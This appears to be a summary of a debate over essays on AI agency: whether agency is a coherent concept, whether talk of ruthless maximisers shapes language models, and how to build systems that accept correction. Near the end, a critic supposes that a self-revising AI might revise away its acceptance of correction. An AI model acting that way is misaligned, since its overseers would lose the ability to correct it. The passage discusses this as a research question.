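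Several replies defended the concept of agency on practical grounds. One reply was that agency may be no worse off than many useful concepts in biology. Another was that companies have strong financial reasons to build goal-driven systems, for example to run businesses or trade shares, so researchers need a way of thinking about these systems whether or not the category is natural. The contributor agreed that these incentives exist but thought that economists exaggerate how precisely incentives shape what people build. The contributor also agreed that if developers did build very strong optimisers, the optimisation, rather than agency as such, might doom us.

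The contributor's most distinctive worry is that describing AI as a ruthless maximiser may make it more like one, because language models train on what people write about them. This sets AI apart from other dangers. Workers on the Manhattan Project could treat uranium as if it were trying to hurt them without changing how it behaved.

*We are confused about agency* disputes the slogan in its title. It argues that statistics, economics and learning theory already explain a good deal about agency, much as evolution and genetics explain a good deal about life, and that there may be no single elegant theory of either. Researchers still don't understand certain specific things, such as how to build a system that reliably accepts correction. The paper argues that they should work on those, because solving a safety problem is more like landing on the moon than discovering relativity.

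One reply was that the prevailing theory, in which agents maximise expected utility, has enough anomalies to suggest that a better theory exists. The author saw no reason to expect one for agents with limited computing power. Another reply contrasted AI researchers with nuclear engineers, who can calculate a power station's output and radiation in advance and prepare for the ways it might fail. Nobody can do this for an agent, and the reply's writer was willing to call that confusion.

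The most relevant exchange was about prediction. The author doubted that there is a general answer to what determines a mind's effects, any more than there is for an embryo or an ecosystem. A critic replied that these are poor comparisons because a mind can, to a large degree, direct itself, whereas an embryo follows many narrow routines and doesn't get back on course if disrupted badly enough. To predict what a mind will do in the long run, the critic argued, one has to know which of its features will survive its own attempts to change them.

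If the critic is right, studying correction separately from agency may not work, because a system that can revise itself might revise whatever made it accept correction. The author replied that people don't have to understand every possible mind. Programmers can't verify arbitrary programs, but they can design particular programs to be verifiable, and AI designers might do the same.
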